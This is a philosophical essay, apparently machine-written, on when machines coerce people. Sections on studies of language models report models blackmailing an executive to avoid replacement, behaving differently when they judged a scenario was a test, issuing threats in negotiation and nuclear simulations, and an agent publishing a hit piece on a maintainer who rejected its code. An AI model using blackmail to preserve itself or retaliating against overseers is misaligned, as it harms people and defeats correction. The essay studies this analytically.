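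Machines are also bad at reassuring people. People can usually tell from a large man's manner that he is harmless, but few know what it means when a robot stands still. Suppose the robot raises its gun only because it is testing its motors when the walker arrives. Anderson discusses a man who jokingly makes a threat he could carry out, and whose hearer takes it seriously. He compares this to firing a gun to scare somebody and hitting her by accident. The joker didn't mean to coerce his hearer, but he is responsible because he was reckless. An owner who lets an armed robot test its motors beside a public path is similarly reckless.

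### Warships and oil rigs

States have more experience displaying weapons without saying what they will do with them. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, so international courts have had to decide which displays are threats.

The International Court of Justice considered such a display in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Albanian guns had fired at British cruisers passing through a strait, and Britain later sent warships through it with their crews at action stations. The Court accepted that Britain wanted to show enough force to discourage the Albanians from firing again, but found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty, partly because the ships kept their guns in the normal position, in line with the ship, rather than pointing them at the shore.

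In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders amounted to an illegal threat in the circumstances. Its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons stated the general rule that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be illegal. The Court accepted that a state's possession of nuclear weapons might suggest that it was prepared to use them, but whether this broke the Charter depended on the kind of use the state had in mind. The Court's position is close to Anderson's reply about power, but it adds a moralised condition. It permits a threat of lawful self-defence, which Anderson would say may still be coercive.

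A few words can turn a show of force into an unlawful threat. In 2000, patrol boats from Suriname approached an oil rig in waters that Guyana also claimed. Their crews ordered the rig to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences, without saying what these would be. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 2007 that the order was an unlawful threat of force.

The order was necessary because Suriname wanted the rig to move. Thomas Schelling called pressure to make someone do something *compellence*, as opposed to *deterrence*, which is meant to keep someone from doing something. A state can deter by preparing its forces and waiting. To compel, it usually has to say what it wants and by when, and the target needs some reason to think the pressure will stop if it complies. A robot with a gun can keep people away from a gate without speaking, but to get the walker's phone, it has to let her know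 what it is demanding.

### How to recognise an unspoken threat

These cases suggest looking for four things before concluding that a machine has made an implicit threat:

- *A demand.* The target can tell what she has to do or avoid. A closed gate may be enough to show this.
- *Capability.* The machine can harm or restrain her, or at least appears to be able to.
- *Apparent readiness.* Something suggests that it may use this ability now, such as a gun that turns towards her.
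- *Context.* The place, the machine's owner and what happened to other people who refused all affect how she should interpret the rest.

The gate robot meets all four conditions. If its gun had stayed pointing at the ground, its apparent readiness would be doubtful, as it was with the British warships. If the robot had turned its gun towards her while a technician was repairing it, the context would suggest an accident.

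A security robot that tells somebody to stand in line is making a demand, but it isn't making a threat if it can only repeat the instruction. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues tested a robot, modelled on human guards, that managed queues at a public event. They noted that getting people to accept a robot's instructions and admonishments is difficult in practice.

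A robot's demand can also be backed by force that the robot itself lacks. If a small unarmed police robot tells a man to come out of a house, he has little to fear from the robot, but he knows that armed officers are waiting behind it. The police are making the threat through the robot. A privately owned robot of the same design would have to rely on its own powers or on a bluff.

Anderson describes bluffers as free riders, because a robber with a fake gun is believed only because other robbers have had real ones. Robots have little such record. Anderson adds that people may not believe a threat based on unfamiliar powers, even if they ought to be terrified. An early guard robot might therefore be dangerous without frightening anyone, while a police robot benefits from the reputation of the police, which isn't the same for everybody. Asaro's *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?* considers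 how automation might affect racial discrimination in police violence. A man whose neighbours have suffered such violence has more reason than others to see a threat in the way a police robot approaches him.

A raised weapon may be a clearer sign of pressure when a robot holds it. A police officer who draws her gun may be protecting herself, whether or not she also wants to frighten the suspect, but a robot has no life to protect. For this reason, after a police robot killed a man in Dallas in 2016, Welinder suggested that robots could reduce the need for deadly force, for instance by confronting an armed suspect in an officer's place.

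### Rules on arming police robots

The Dallas police attached a bomb to a robot and used it to kill a man who had been shooting at people. The explosion was direct force, so it was coercion on Anderson's account but not on Nozick's. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, explained at the time that the US Constitution governs lethal force by police in the same way whether an officer fires a gun or operates a robot remotely.

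More specific rules have varied by place. In 2015, North Dakota prohibited lethal weapons on police drones, but not less lethal ones. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) described the use of force by police robots as rare, but argued that robots equipped to use force would require systematically rethinking the rules.

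The Policing Project's *Force*, a set of proposals from a group at New York University, would bar police from arming a robot for use against people, using one in a way that was reasonably likely to injure anyone, or using one to "physically threaten a person". The last rule covers shows of force that a ban on weapons alone would allow, such as driving a heavy unarmed robot at somebody until he backs away.

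According to *Policing Police Robots*, we can expect at least some future police robots to be artificially intelligent and capable of using "legitimate coercive force". In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls on robotics researchers to stop designing robots that use violence against people. He argues that the legal rules on police force require much subtler judgements than recognising raised hands, which a robot might learn to do. His point also applies to threats, because a person facing an armed robot has a reason to surrender only if the robot will detect the surrender.

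### Whether people obey robot guards

In a field experiment published in 2018, researchers stationed a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, at an exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. The robot told people that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. It blocked the button that opened the door but left people room to go round. The researchers hadn't recruited anyone beforehand, so the participants didn't know they were in an experiment.

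In the milder version, the robot spoke and held a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. In the other version, it had no sign but spread its arms and raised its body when people kept coming, moving its arms faster if they approached faster. People rated this robot more aggressive (2.35 versus 1.73 on a five-point scale), but only 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed.

The display therefore didn't make people more obedient, and may have made them less so. But the groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, or to the missing sign. Among those who saw the robot spread its arms, the people who obeyed rated it slightly less aggressive than those who didn't (2.28 and 2.44), but this difference is also too small to show much.

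The researchers suspected that people obeyed out of trust, partly because those who obeyed scored higher on a question about feeling safe. But the question was confusing, because it was about how safe people felt, yet a score of 5 was defined as "extremely unsafe". If participants followed that definition, those who obeyed felt less safe, which would suggest that they obeyed out of fear.

There is better evidence that people ignore a robot they don't expect to do anything. ZME Science (2016) reported an experiment in which people took as much food with a robot watching over it as without one. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz thought it very unlikely that they believed the robot could object or report them. By the four tests, they may have understood the demand but seen no capability.

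People also obey robots that aren't threatening them. Another ZME Science (2016) report described a simulated emergency in which all the volunteers followed a robot's directions, even when it had earlier led them to the wrong room or broken down. According to the report, they obeyed because the robot had become an "authority figure". Nobody feared what the robot would do if they disobeyed, so their obedience is not evidence of coercion.

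A robot's authority may come from the people behind it. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, either a person or a small humanoid robot called Nao told participants to continue a very tedious task. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat and 46% obeyed the robot. Some argued with the robot before reluctantly obeying it. The researchers noted that participants may have transferred the robot's authority to a person. Someone who has agreed to help a scientist may carry on for the scientist's sake, whether a person or a robot gives the instructions.

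Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, reported similar results from a series of experiments in which about half the participants continued after saying they wanted to stop. They found no effect from the robot's physical form or apparent autonomy, and suggested that its perceived authority may matter more. Researchers who ran three user studies in 2024 also cautioned against attributing compliance to trust, and traced it partly to the context and to media references.

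So most of the evidence suggests that people deferred to the robot or to those in charge of it, and little of it suggests fear. However, these experiments were unlikely to find fear, because none of the robots could punish anyone and going to another door took almost no effort. To separate the explanations, researchers could have the same robot make the same demand with and without a visible means of restraint, and then change only its uniform or logo. But ethics committees would be reluctant to approve a means of restraint that frightened people. Most of the experiments are also at least eight years old, and people who are more used to robots may react differently.

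### Machines that prevent instead of threaten

A machine that can stop people from doing something may not need to frighten them. For example, some American lenders fit cars with a device that lets them disable the starter remotely, such as when a borrower misses a payment.

Nozick's account excludes the lockout itself, because nobody has given the borrower a choice about whether to drive. It might cover the lender's statements before and after the lockout. The lender may have told her that the car would stop working if she missed a payment, and may now tell her that it will start again once she pays. Whether these statements are threats depends on the baseline. The lender would probably compare itself to a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

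Anderson's account can include the lockout, since he regards prevention as the main form of coercion, which for him includes denying people the tools they need for ordinary life. The lender's power depends on where the borrower lives. In a city with good buses, she loses some convenience, but in the countryside she may be unable to get to work, buy food or see a doctor. The lender could reply that Anderson excludes weakness that is the target's own fault. That is reasonable if she spent the money on a holiday, but less so if the bank's mistake delayed the payment.

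A court may also order a drunk driver to fit an ignition lock, which requires him to pass a breath test before the car will start. The lock prevents only one activity, and he can still take a taxi. But the state's wider powers back the order, as they back a parking fine, because he may go to prison if he bypasses the lock. If he had bought the same lock because he didn't trust his judgement, nobody would be coercing him.

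*Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* argues that Anderson's enforcement approach better suits a theory of which political decisions require justification to the public. Suppose a government replaces speeding fines with software that makes it impossible for cars to exceed the speed limit. On Nozick's account, the government has stopped coercing drivers, because it no longer threatens them with anything. Yet drivers who could once speed and pay the fine now can't speed at all. On Anderson's account, the government is still coercing them, and the software makes the coercion more effective.

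## Whether the target must give way

A threat works only on people who give in to it, whereas a speed limiter works on everyone who drives the car. Suppose ten walkers come to the gate, and the robot tells each one that it will shoot anyone who passes. Nine go home. The tenth decides that the gun is a toy and walks through, unharmed because the gun jams. The robot threatened all ten but got its way with only nine, so it is unclear whether it coerced the tenth.

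### Coercion and attempted coercion

On Nozick's account, the robot coerced nine walkers and only tried to coerce one, because two of his conditions require that the target gives way and that she does so partly because of the threat. Philosophers call this the *success condition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is apparently the majority view. McCloskey, Gorr, Mitchell Berman and Garnett share it, and Craig Carr rejects it.

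Ordinary language gives some support to both sides. "He coerced her into signing, but she didn't sign" is a contradiction, just as "He persuaded her to sign, but she didn't" would be. But it makes sense to say that a policeman used coercion on a suspect who never confessed.

The success condition makes most sense from the target's point of view. If she defies the threat, she hasn't done anything under coercion, so there is no act to excuse and no agreement to set aside. Her defiance may also show that the threat was too weak to count as coercion. In their work on bargaining, Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models the example of a protester who threatens to stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer stops making a product. The manufacturer will presumably carry on, and it would be odd to say that the protester nearly coerced it.

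If one focuses on the coercer's conduct, requiring the target to give way looks arbitrary, because success may depend on the target's mood that day. With language models, it can depend on chance. Their software usually picks each word partly at random, so a model may give in to a threat on one run and refuse the identical threat on the next. If coercion requires success, the sender coerced the model the first time but not the second, though he did the same thing both times.

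A defender of the success condition can accept that a failed threat can be as bad a thing to do as a successful one. Luck can decide whether a threat succeeds, just as it can decide whether a man who fires at his enemy commits murder or attempted murder. People distinguish those two crimes without thinking much better of the man who missed.

Lamond's solution is to reserve *coercion* for attempts that succeed and to use *coerciveness* for a quality of the attempt itself. The robot's threat to the tenth walker was coercive, although the robot didn't coerce her. English law treats blackmail similarly, since the offence is complete once the blackmailer has made his demand, even if the victim goes straight to the police.

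Having two words is useful when the coercer is a machine. Someone deciding whether to switch off the gate robot needs to know how coercive its threats are, and it hardly matters how many walkers defied them, but a court deciding whether to excuse what a walker did needs to know whether she did it because of the threat.

It can be hard to say what a target did because of a threat. Nozick raised this problem but left it unsolved. Suppose the walker can go home by the road or across a field, and she takes the road. The robot made her turn back, but it is less clear that the robot coerced her into taking the road. It is also not clear that the robot coerced her into missing a friend who was waiting on the other side of the estate, especially if she had forgotten about him.

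The success condition gives its strangest results when the coercer doesn't need the target's cooperation. A bouncer tells a customer to leave and can carry her out if she refuses. On Nozick's account, he coerces her if she walks out, but not if she resists and he has to carry her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that walking out may be no more voluntary than being carried, because she ends up outside either way. Anderson's enforcement approach counts both as coercion.

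The email agent is in a weaker position than the bouncer. It can't cancel its own replacement, so if the engineer refuses and the agent sends the messages, it has harmed her and gained nothing. Because coercers like this depend on the target's decision, a separate word for successful coercion is more useful.

### How much pressure is enough

A target may also give in to a threat that she could easily have ignored. Wertheimer does not count such cases as coercion, because she had a reasonable alternative. For him, whether an alternative is reasonable is partly a moral question. Other philosophers have tried to describe the pressure that a threat puts on its target.

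Harry Frankfurt counts a threat as coercive only if it produces a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the target complies whether or not she wants to or thinks it reasonable. He wants coercion to remove her moral responsibility for what she does, and he thinks only overwhelming pressure could do that. If the engineer panics and cancels the replacement before thinking about it, he might agree that she was coerced, but he would probably disagree if she spends the night weighing her marriage against the new system and cancels in the morning.

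Few philosophers besides Frankfurt have required a coercive threat to overpower the will. Many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally, and most blackmail victims presumably have time to think. Offers can also arouse irresistible desires. A dealer who offers an addict a free dose may overpower his will more completely than a robber would.

Mark Fowler thinks a target has "no choice" if defying the threat would be contrary to practical reason, even if she could bring herself to defy it. On this view, an engineer can be coerced even if she calmly decides that letting the messages go out would be irrational. However, Fowler also suggests testing whether the threat violates the target's autonomy, and a false warning may violate it too.

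For Feinberg, the pressure on the target doesn't have to be irresistible, only strong enough to make her choice unfree. He compares combinations of threats and demands, and suggests ways of calculating the "total coercive burden" on the target, which depends on the demand as well as the threat. The engineer might readily postpone the replacement for a week to protect her secret, but agonise for days if the agent wanted her to steal a colleague's password.

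Because the pressure depends on the particular target, the agent may not know whether it is coercing anyone. Feinberg's account also implies that an offer is coercive if it creates as much pressure as a coercive threat. A supplier that offered the engineer an enormous bribe to keep the old system might therefore coerce her.

Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is voluntary unless the person made it *because* they had no acceptable alternative. On this view, if the engineer had already decided that the new system was worse and cancelled the replacement for that reason, she acted voluntarily, even though the agent's message had left her no acceptable alternative.

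Olsaretti also distinguishes voluntariness from freedom, which depends on what a person can actually do. This helps explain why bluffs are puzzling. If the agent can't reach the husband, the engineer is still free to replace it and keep her secret. But she doesn't know this, so if she gives in, she doesn't do so voluntarily.

However, a person may lack acceptable alternatives without anyone having caused this. Olsaretti wants her account to show what coerced choices share with choices people make under certain market conditions. On her account, a worker who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work may act as involuntarily as a robbery victim. Like Wood's definition, her account needs a further condition to show that someone is coercing the worker.

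Olsaretti's account is the easiest of these to apply when the target is a language model. Frankfurt's requires a desire that can overrule the model's better judgement, and Feinberg's requires something the model finds unwelcome. Olsaretti's requires a standard for deciding which options are acceptable, and the model's instructions may provide one. In one prompt, Oesterheld and colleagues told models to act only for the user's benefit and to give in to highly effective threats but never to silly or empty ones. Under those instructions, giving in to a highly effective threat is the model's only acceptable option.

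A threat can coerce a model even if the model's instructions tell it to give in. A bank may tell its staff to hand over the money if someone points a gun at them. A teller who follows this rule wouldn't have handed over anything without the gun, and everyone would still say that the robber coerced her. The instructions matter more when measuring how easily models give in, since a model ordered to comply will look more yielding than it would otherwise.

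A policy of giving in may also encourage threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if the law readily excuses people who yield to threats, yielding becomes more reasonable and making threats becomes more profitable. By contrast, excusing sailors for what they do in a storm doesn't make storms more frequent. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice, because anyone who learns that an agent gives in to serious threats has a reason to make one.

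### Blackmail in simulated companies

The best-known tests of coercion by language models had no real target who could give way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models access to the email of a fictional company. In the main blackmail scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

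Under the success condition, the models coerced nobody, because there was no executive to give in. Frankfurt's, Feinberg's and Olsaretti's accounts are also hard to apply, since there was nobody to feel the pressure or look for an alternative. In Lamond's terms, the tests measured how often the models did something coercive, which a company would want to know before giving a model access to its email. Similarly, a robber who mistakes a dummy for a shopkeeper and demands money at gunpoint shows that he is willing to threaten people, even though nobody is there to give in.

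This comparison assumes that the models took the scenario to be real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. So some of the runs may be more like a robber who suspects that he is looking at a dummy.

A common objection is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic called its early blackmail scenarios "contrived and extremely unlikely", according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. This limits what we can predict from the rates. But a man who blackmails somebody only because of very unusual circumstances is still a blackmailer, so the contrived scenario is no reason to deny that the models made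 threats.

The tests also covered a limited range of targets. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that they examined whether agents would threaten or harm people defending a company's legitimate interests. Its own experiments examine agents whose goals for the company conflict with ethical norms. The blackmail rates don't show whether a model would be more willing to threaten a manager who was covering up a crime or would help him.

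### Agents negotiating a meeting

Smith and colleagues gave the target a chance to respond. In one of their tests, two agents negotiated a meeting time on behalf of different users. One agent was told to get its user's preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. When it was instead told to negotiate fairly, it got that slot in only 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | Ended without a deal |
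|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The 53.5% figure counts runs in which an agent instructed to coerce got its way, whether or not it coerced anyone, so it isn't the success rate of coercion itself. Some models hardly ever followed the instruction. Across all the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs (0.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240 (0.2%). Other agents may have won by being stubborn. Agents instructed to persuade got their preferred slot in more than a third of runs, so some of the agents instructed to coerce would probably have got theirs without making threats.

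The few threats the Claude models made were mild. The models threatened to give the other agent a bad review or report for its part in the collaboration. If the target cares more about its user's diary than about its own record, it can accept the bad review and refuse the slot. By Olsaretti's test, a target that had this alternative but agreed to the slot anyway would have done so voluntarily. On Nozick's account, though, even a mild threat could be coercion if the target gave in to avoid the review.

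Many of the negotiations that ended without a deal failed because the target, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise rather than simply refusing, and the other agent held out for its first choice. A target that offers a compromise because of a threat has given way a little. Ellsberg's robber likewise coerced the bank teller into handing over some of the money but not the rest, so one has to specify the demand before deciding whether coercion succeeded.

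Failed coercion left both users worse off, because they ended up with no meeting. But the measured failure rate may be too high, because the negotiations with coercion had a limit of 8 turns, compared with 12 for the others. Some might have ended in a deal if they had gone on longer.

The reviewing agents never cited a threat when they approved another agent's work. If they reported their reasons accurately, the success condition wasn't met. But people who give in to threats often prefer to cite some other reason, and Smith and colleagues suggest that an argument might let an agent concede without appearing to back down. One could test this by repeating the conversation with the same arguments but without the threat. If the target approved just as often, the threat probably made no difference.

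Nozick also requires the target to recognise that it is facing a threat. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, a forthcoming paper by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, examines the related question of how language models reason about the two. According to Smith and colleagues, the paper doesn't test how well models can use threats to influence others.

### Nuclear threats that mostly failed

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the targets could threaten back. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and chose an actual one, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

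The threats usually failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts and displays to actual strikes. Once the threatener had reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons, the rate fell to 18%.

These figures are an imprecise measure of successful coercion. A leader who reduces his attacks may still refuse his opponent's demands. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. A threat meant to deter can also succeed when the opponent merely stays where it is, and a count of de-escalations leaves that out.

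GPT-5.2's restraint shows why the second half of the success condition matters. In games without a deadline, it often held back from using nuclear weapons while it lost territory, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. If it held back partly because of what its opponent might do, its opponent may have coerced it. But when GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. This suggests it was reluctant to escalate regardless of what the other side did, a reluctance Payne tentatively attributes to its training. When a deadline meant that holding back would lose the game, it escalated much further and won six of eight games.

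In one game of a scenario with a deadline, Gemini told GPT-5.2 to cease all operations immediately or face a full nuclear strike on its cities. The threat seems to have failed, since GPT-5.2 won both games it played in that scenario. On Nozick's account, the threat was therefore only attempted coercion. Lamond could still say that it was highly coercive.

Payne suggests two possible reasons why the models refused to make concessions. Training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or they may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation. In one game, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would see that sustained pressure could defeat it. That worry is sensible for a state that expects more crises, but it matters less in a game that is about to end.

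The models also had nothing to lose outside the game. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, it may be impossible to coerce them in Frankfurt's sense, because a nuclear threat can't give them an overwhelming desire to avoid the attack. Olsaretti's account could still apply, since a model can compare surrender with annihilation and judge one of them unacceptable without fearing either.

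The simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told of the mistake. If the opponent then backed down, it was giving way to pressure that nobody had intended. Requiring the coercer to have an aim would exclude this case.

Sometimes a model tried to take advantage of its accident. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. If GPT-5.2 used this belief to extract a concession, it would be like a robber whose gun goes off by mistake and who then uses the shot to frighten his victim.

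### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing graphs. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer who helps decide which changes the project accepts. He explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he also said that the task was meant for new programmers and that the agent's code wasn't good enough.

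The agent researched Shambaugh's earlier work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy, claiming that he felt threatened by competition and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh believed that the agent had written and published the article on its own, though he couldn't prove it. He later announced that its operator had come forward. If a person ordered the attack, that person used the agent as the criminals used the ransomware; otherwise, the case is closer to that of the email agent.

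Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He didn't accept it, so under the success condition the agent didn't coerce him.

It is less clear whether the agent attempted to coerce Shambaugh. A blackmailer threatens to publish something unless he gets what he wants, but this agent published first. The Decoder doesn't mention any earlier threat, or any offer to remove the article if Shambaugh changed his mind. The agent therefore harmed him without giving him an obvious way to prevent it, which looks more like retaliation than blackmail.

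Retaliation can still put pressure on people. A maintainer who reads the article might hesitate to reject another agent's code. A biologist might call the attack punishment because of that deterrent effect, but the effect doesn't show that the agent intended to deter anyone. Better evidence of intent would be that the agent attacked only maintainers who were likely to see its code again, or that it stopped when they promised to be more welcoming.

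It would also help to know whether the agent would have withdrawn the article if Shambaugh had accepted the code. If so, it was probably using the article as leverage. The Decoder reports that the agent later published an apology while continuing to submit code to other projects. Blackmailers don't usually apologise before they get what they want, so the apology is some evidence against leverage, though the agent may only have been responding to the bad publicity.

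The article might instead have been manipulation, since the agent was trying to make Shambaugh ashamed of a reasonable decision. Shame alone isn't the kind of penalty a coercer threatens, but damage to a person's reputation can be. Shambaugh imagined an employer's software finding the article and wrongly concluding that he was prejudiced. He also said that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side. So the article probably did him some harm, and threatening to publish a second one unless he accepted the code would have been attempted coercion.

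An agent could also pressure a maintainer by inventing supporters. Suppose it creates a dozen fake accounts that all complain he is holding the project back. This is deception, because the users don't exist, and it may be manipulation if it exploits his fear of letting people down. But it isn't attempted coercion unless he has reason to think they will do something to him if he refuses, such as complain to his employer. If they threaten this and he still rejects the code, he won't need an excuse for accepting bad work, but the agent will have made the same threat as if he had given in.

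## Stated aims and proportionality

Whether a threat succeeds does not determine whether it is justified. Suppose a police robot finds a man kicking somebody on the ground and says, "Stop, or I will stun you." He stops. Few people would object to the threat, but people might defend it in two ways. Some might say that it wasn't coercion, because the man had no right to carry on kicking, while others might say that it was coercion and that coercing him was right.

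### Justified coercion or no coercion at all

On Cheyney Ryan's definition, the robot didn't coerce the man. Ryan counts an act as coercive only if it is morally objectionable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A good aim and a measured threat can keep an act from being coercion if they keep it from violating anyone's rights. A good aim alone isn't always enough. If the robot had threatened to stun the man's daughter, its aim would have been just as good, but she had done nothing to lose her right not to be stunned.

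William Edmundson applies similar reasoning to the state. If the state may punish burglars, then in threatening to punish them it doesn't propose to make them worse off than they ought to be. On this view, enforcing just laws is not coercive. This result is awkward because most writers from Aquinas onwards treated law enforcement as a central case of coercion.

Ryan's definition also makes coercion hard to investigate. Suppose two cities buy the same model of police robot, and one uses it to stop assaults while the other uses it to break up peaceful protests. The robots say the same words and carry the same stun guns, but under Ryan's definition only the second city's robot coerces people. An inspector who wanted to count the coercive acts of a city's robots would first have to decide which of its laws were just. The encyclopedia objects to moralised definitions partly for this reason. An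 agent with the power to coerce can use it for any purpose, and a robot's purpose might be changed with one software update, so people need a word for the technique whether or not its present purpose is good.

Zimmerman and Anderson don't make coercion depend on a prior moral judgement. On their view, the robot coerces the man who is kicking somebody, and its aim can justify the coercion but doesn't affect whether it counts as coercion. Kant's justification of state coercion fits this usage. He accepted that coercion hinders freedom, but thought it permissible when it hinders somebody who is hindering the freedom of others.

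The drawback of this view is that calling an act "coercion" no longer condemns it. If the man complains that the police coerced him, they can agree and ask what they should have done instead. Anyone who wants to show that a threat was wrong must give a further argument about who made it, against whom, for what purpose and with what alternatives.

Wertheimer and Lamond take a middle position, that coercion is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless other considerations outweigh the objection to it. Jailing people, unlike rewarding them, needs a justification, and the state can often provide one. Edmundson replies that a moralised theory gives no reason to be even slightly suspicious of law enforcement that is just.

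For machines, the non-moralised usage seems more practical. A city can require its robots to record every threat they make, and people can then argue about which were justified. On Ryan's definition, people would have to settle that question before they knew which threats to record.

### What makes a threat wrong

If some coercion is justified, something must distinguish wrongful threats from the rest. According to the *inheritance view*, which Berman and Haksar defend in different versions, a threat inherits its wrongness from the threatened act. For example, threatening to shoot a walker for crossing an estate is wrong because shooting her for that would be wrong.

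White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, gives examples that support this. A boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports on time, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, although he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. A private detective may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays her $1,000, but a police detective may not, because investigating is already her duty. The demand is the same in each pair, and the wrongful threat puts no more pressure on the target than the permissible one. Frankfurt's idea that a coercive threat overpowers the will therefore can't explain the difference.

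Courts sometimes reason in the same way. A US prosecutor offered a man called Hayes five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forgery, and threatened to charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence, if he did not. The Supreme Court allowed the threat because the prosecutor was free to bring the second charge anyway.

It is less clear why threatening a wrongful act should itself be wrong. Haksar explains that people who make such threats are normally ready to do wrong, and that this readiness is itself wrong. But suppose Gray tells Black she will break his finger unless he gives her some information. White points out that Black has the same complaint against her whether or not she is bluffing. Gray could instead threaten to break somebody else's finger. Her readiness to do that wrongs the other person, but she also seems to wrong Black by using that readiness to control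 him.

Benjamin Sachs suggests that making a threat is a form of "self-incitement", because people who have made one are more likely to carry it out. Something similar may happen with a language model, because its earlier messages are part of the input it uses to produce the next one. A model that has written "I will send these on Friday" may be more likely to send them than one that hasn't.

The inheritance view also has counterexamples in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* describes Gregory Kavka's view that it might be right to threaten nuclear retaliation even if it would be wrong to retaliate. Kavka also argued that a rational and moral person couldn't form the intention that would make this threat credible. Automating the threat avoids this difficulty, but only by arranging the wrongful act in advance.

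Blackmail is often a counterexample of the opposite kind. Suppose Red knows Gold is having an affair, and it would be permissible for him to tell her husband. He still may not demand money for keeping quiet. Likewise, a man has the right to burn the only copy of his own book, but it would be wrong of him to threaten to burn it unless a woman goes out with him.

White therefore keeps only half of the inheritance view. If an act would be wrong, there is a presumption against threatening it, but a threat can also be wrong when the act would not be. He explains both kinds of wrongful threat by the shift of responsibility described earlier. A mugger shifts to his victim the responsibility for preventing his crime, although he would still be to blame for shooting her. The author with the manuscript shifts the responsibility for looking after his own interests.

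In the blackmail case, Red lets whether he tells Gold's husband depend on whether she pays, when he ought to decide by weighing the damage to the marriage against the reasons for telling him. White notes that it would be less objectionable for Red to threaten exposure unless Gold confessed to her husband herself, since that demand is related to the reasons for telling him. The email agent's demand is not, because whether the engineer's husband ought to know about her affair doesn't depend on which software her company uses.

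Responsibility also helps separate threats from warnings. If someone tells a newcomer that Ralph punches people who mention his nose, she has to be as careful as if Ralph had threatened her. But the person who warned her isn't refusing any responsibility of his own.

In *rethinking the formula of humanity*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Japa Pallikkathayil starts from the victim's options instead. A mugger wrongfully takes away the victim's option of keeping both her money and her life. Without the options she is entitled to, she can't really consent to his having the money, or bind herself by a promise. Pallikkathayil says the victim has lost "normative authority".

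White doubts that the missing option explains this. Someone who threatens to pour beer over a customer's head if she sits at the bar takes away her option of sitting there and staying dry. Someone who takes the last stool also removes that option, but does not wrong her. An appraiser who breaks an appointment and offers to come a day earlier takes away an option that the owner was entitled to, yet the owner can still consent to let the appraiser in.

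These objections are fair, but Pallikkathayil's approach has an advantage when the coercer is a machine. Even if we haven't decided whether the email agent has responsibilities, we can ask whether the engineer was entitled to refuse a contract and keep her secret.

Lovett thinks coercion is wrong because it creates a relationship of subordination. A mayor is under a mugger's power while he points a gun at her, even if she is far more powerful than he is during the rest of the year. A hiker who has to burn her banknotes to survive a freezing night loses her money, but she isn't subordinate to anyone, because nobody can have a social relationship with the weather.

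It is hard to say whether a robot is more like the mugger or the weather. If the gate robot's owner uses it to keep people out, the walker is under the owner's power. The engineer may be under nobody's power in Lovett's sense, although her position is otherwise much more like a blackmail victim's than the hiker's.

### Coercing people for their own good

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may interfere with somebody's freedom only to protect themselves or others. If a competent adult is about to do something that harms only himself, others may reason or plead with him, but not force him or threaten him with a penalty.

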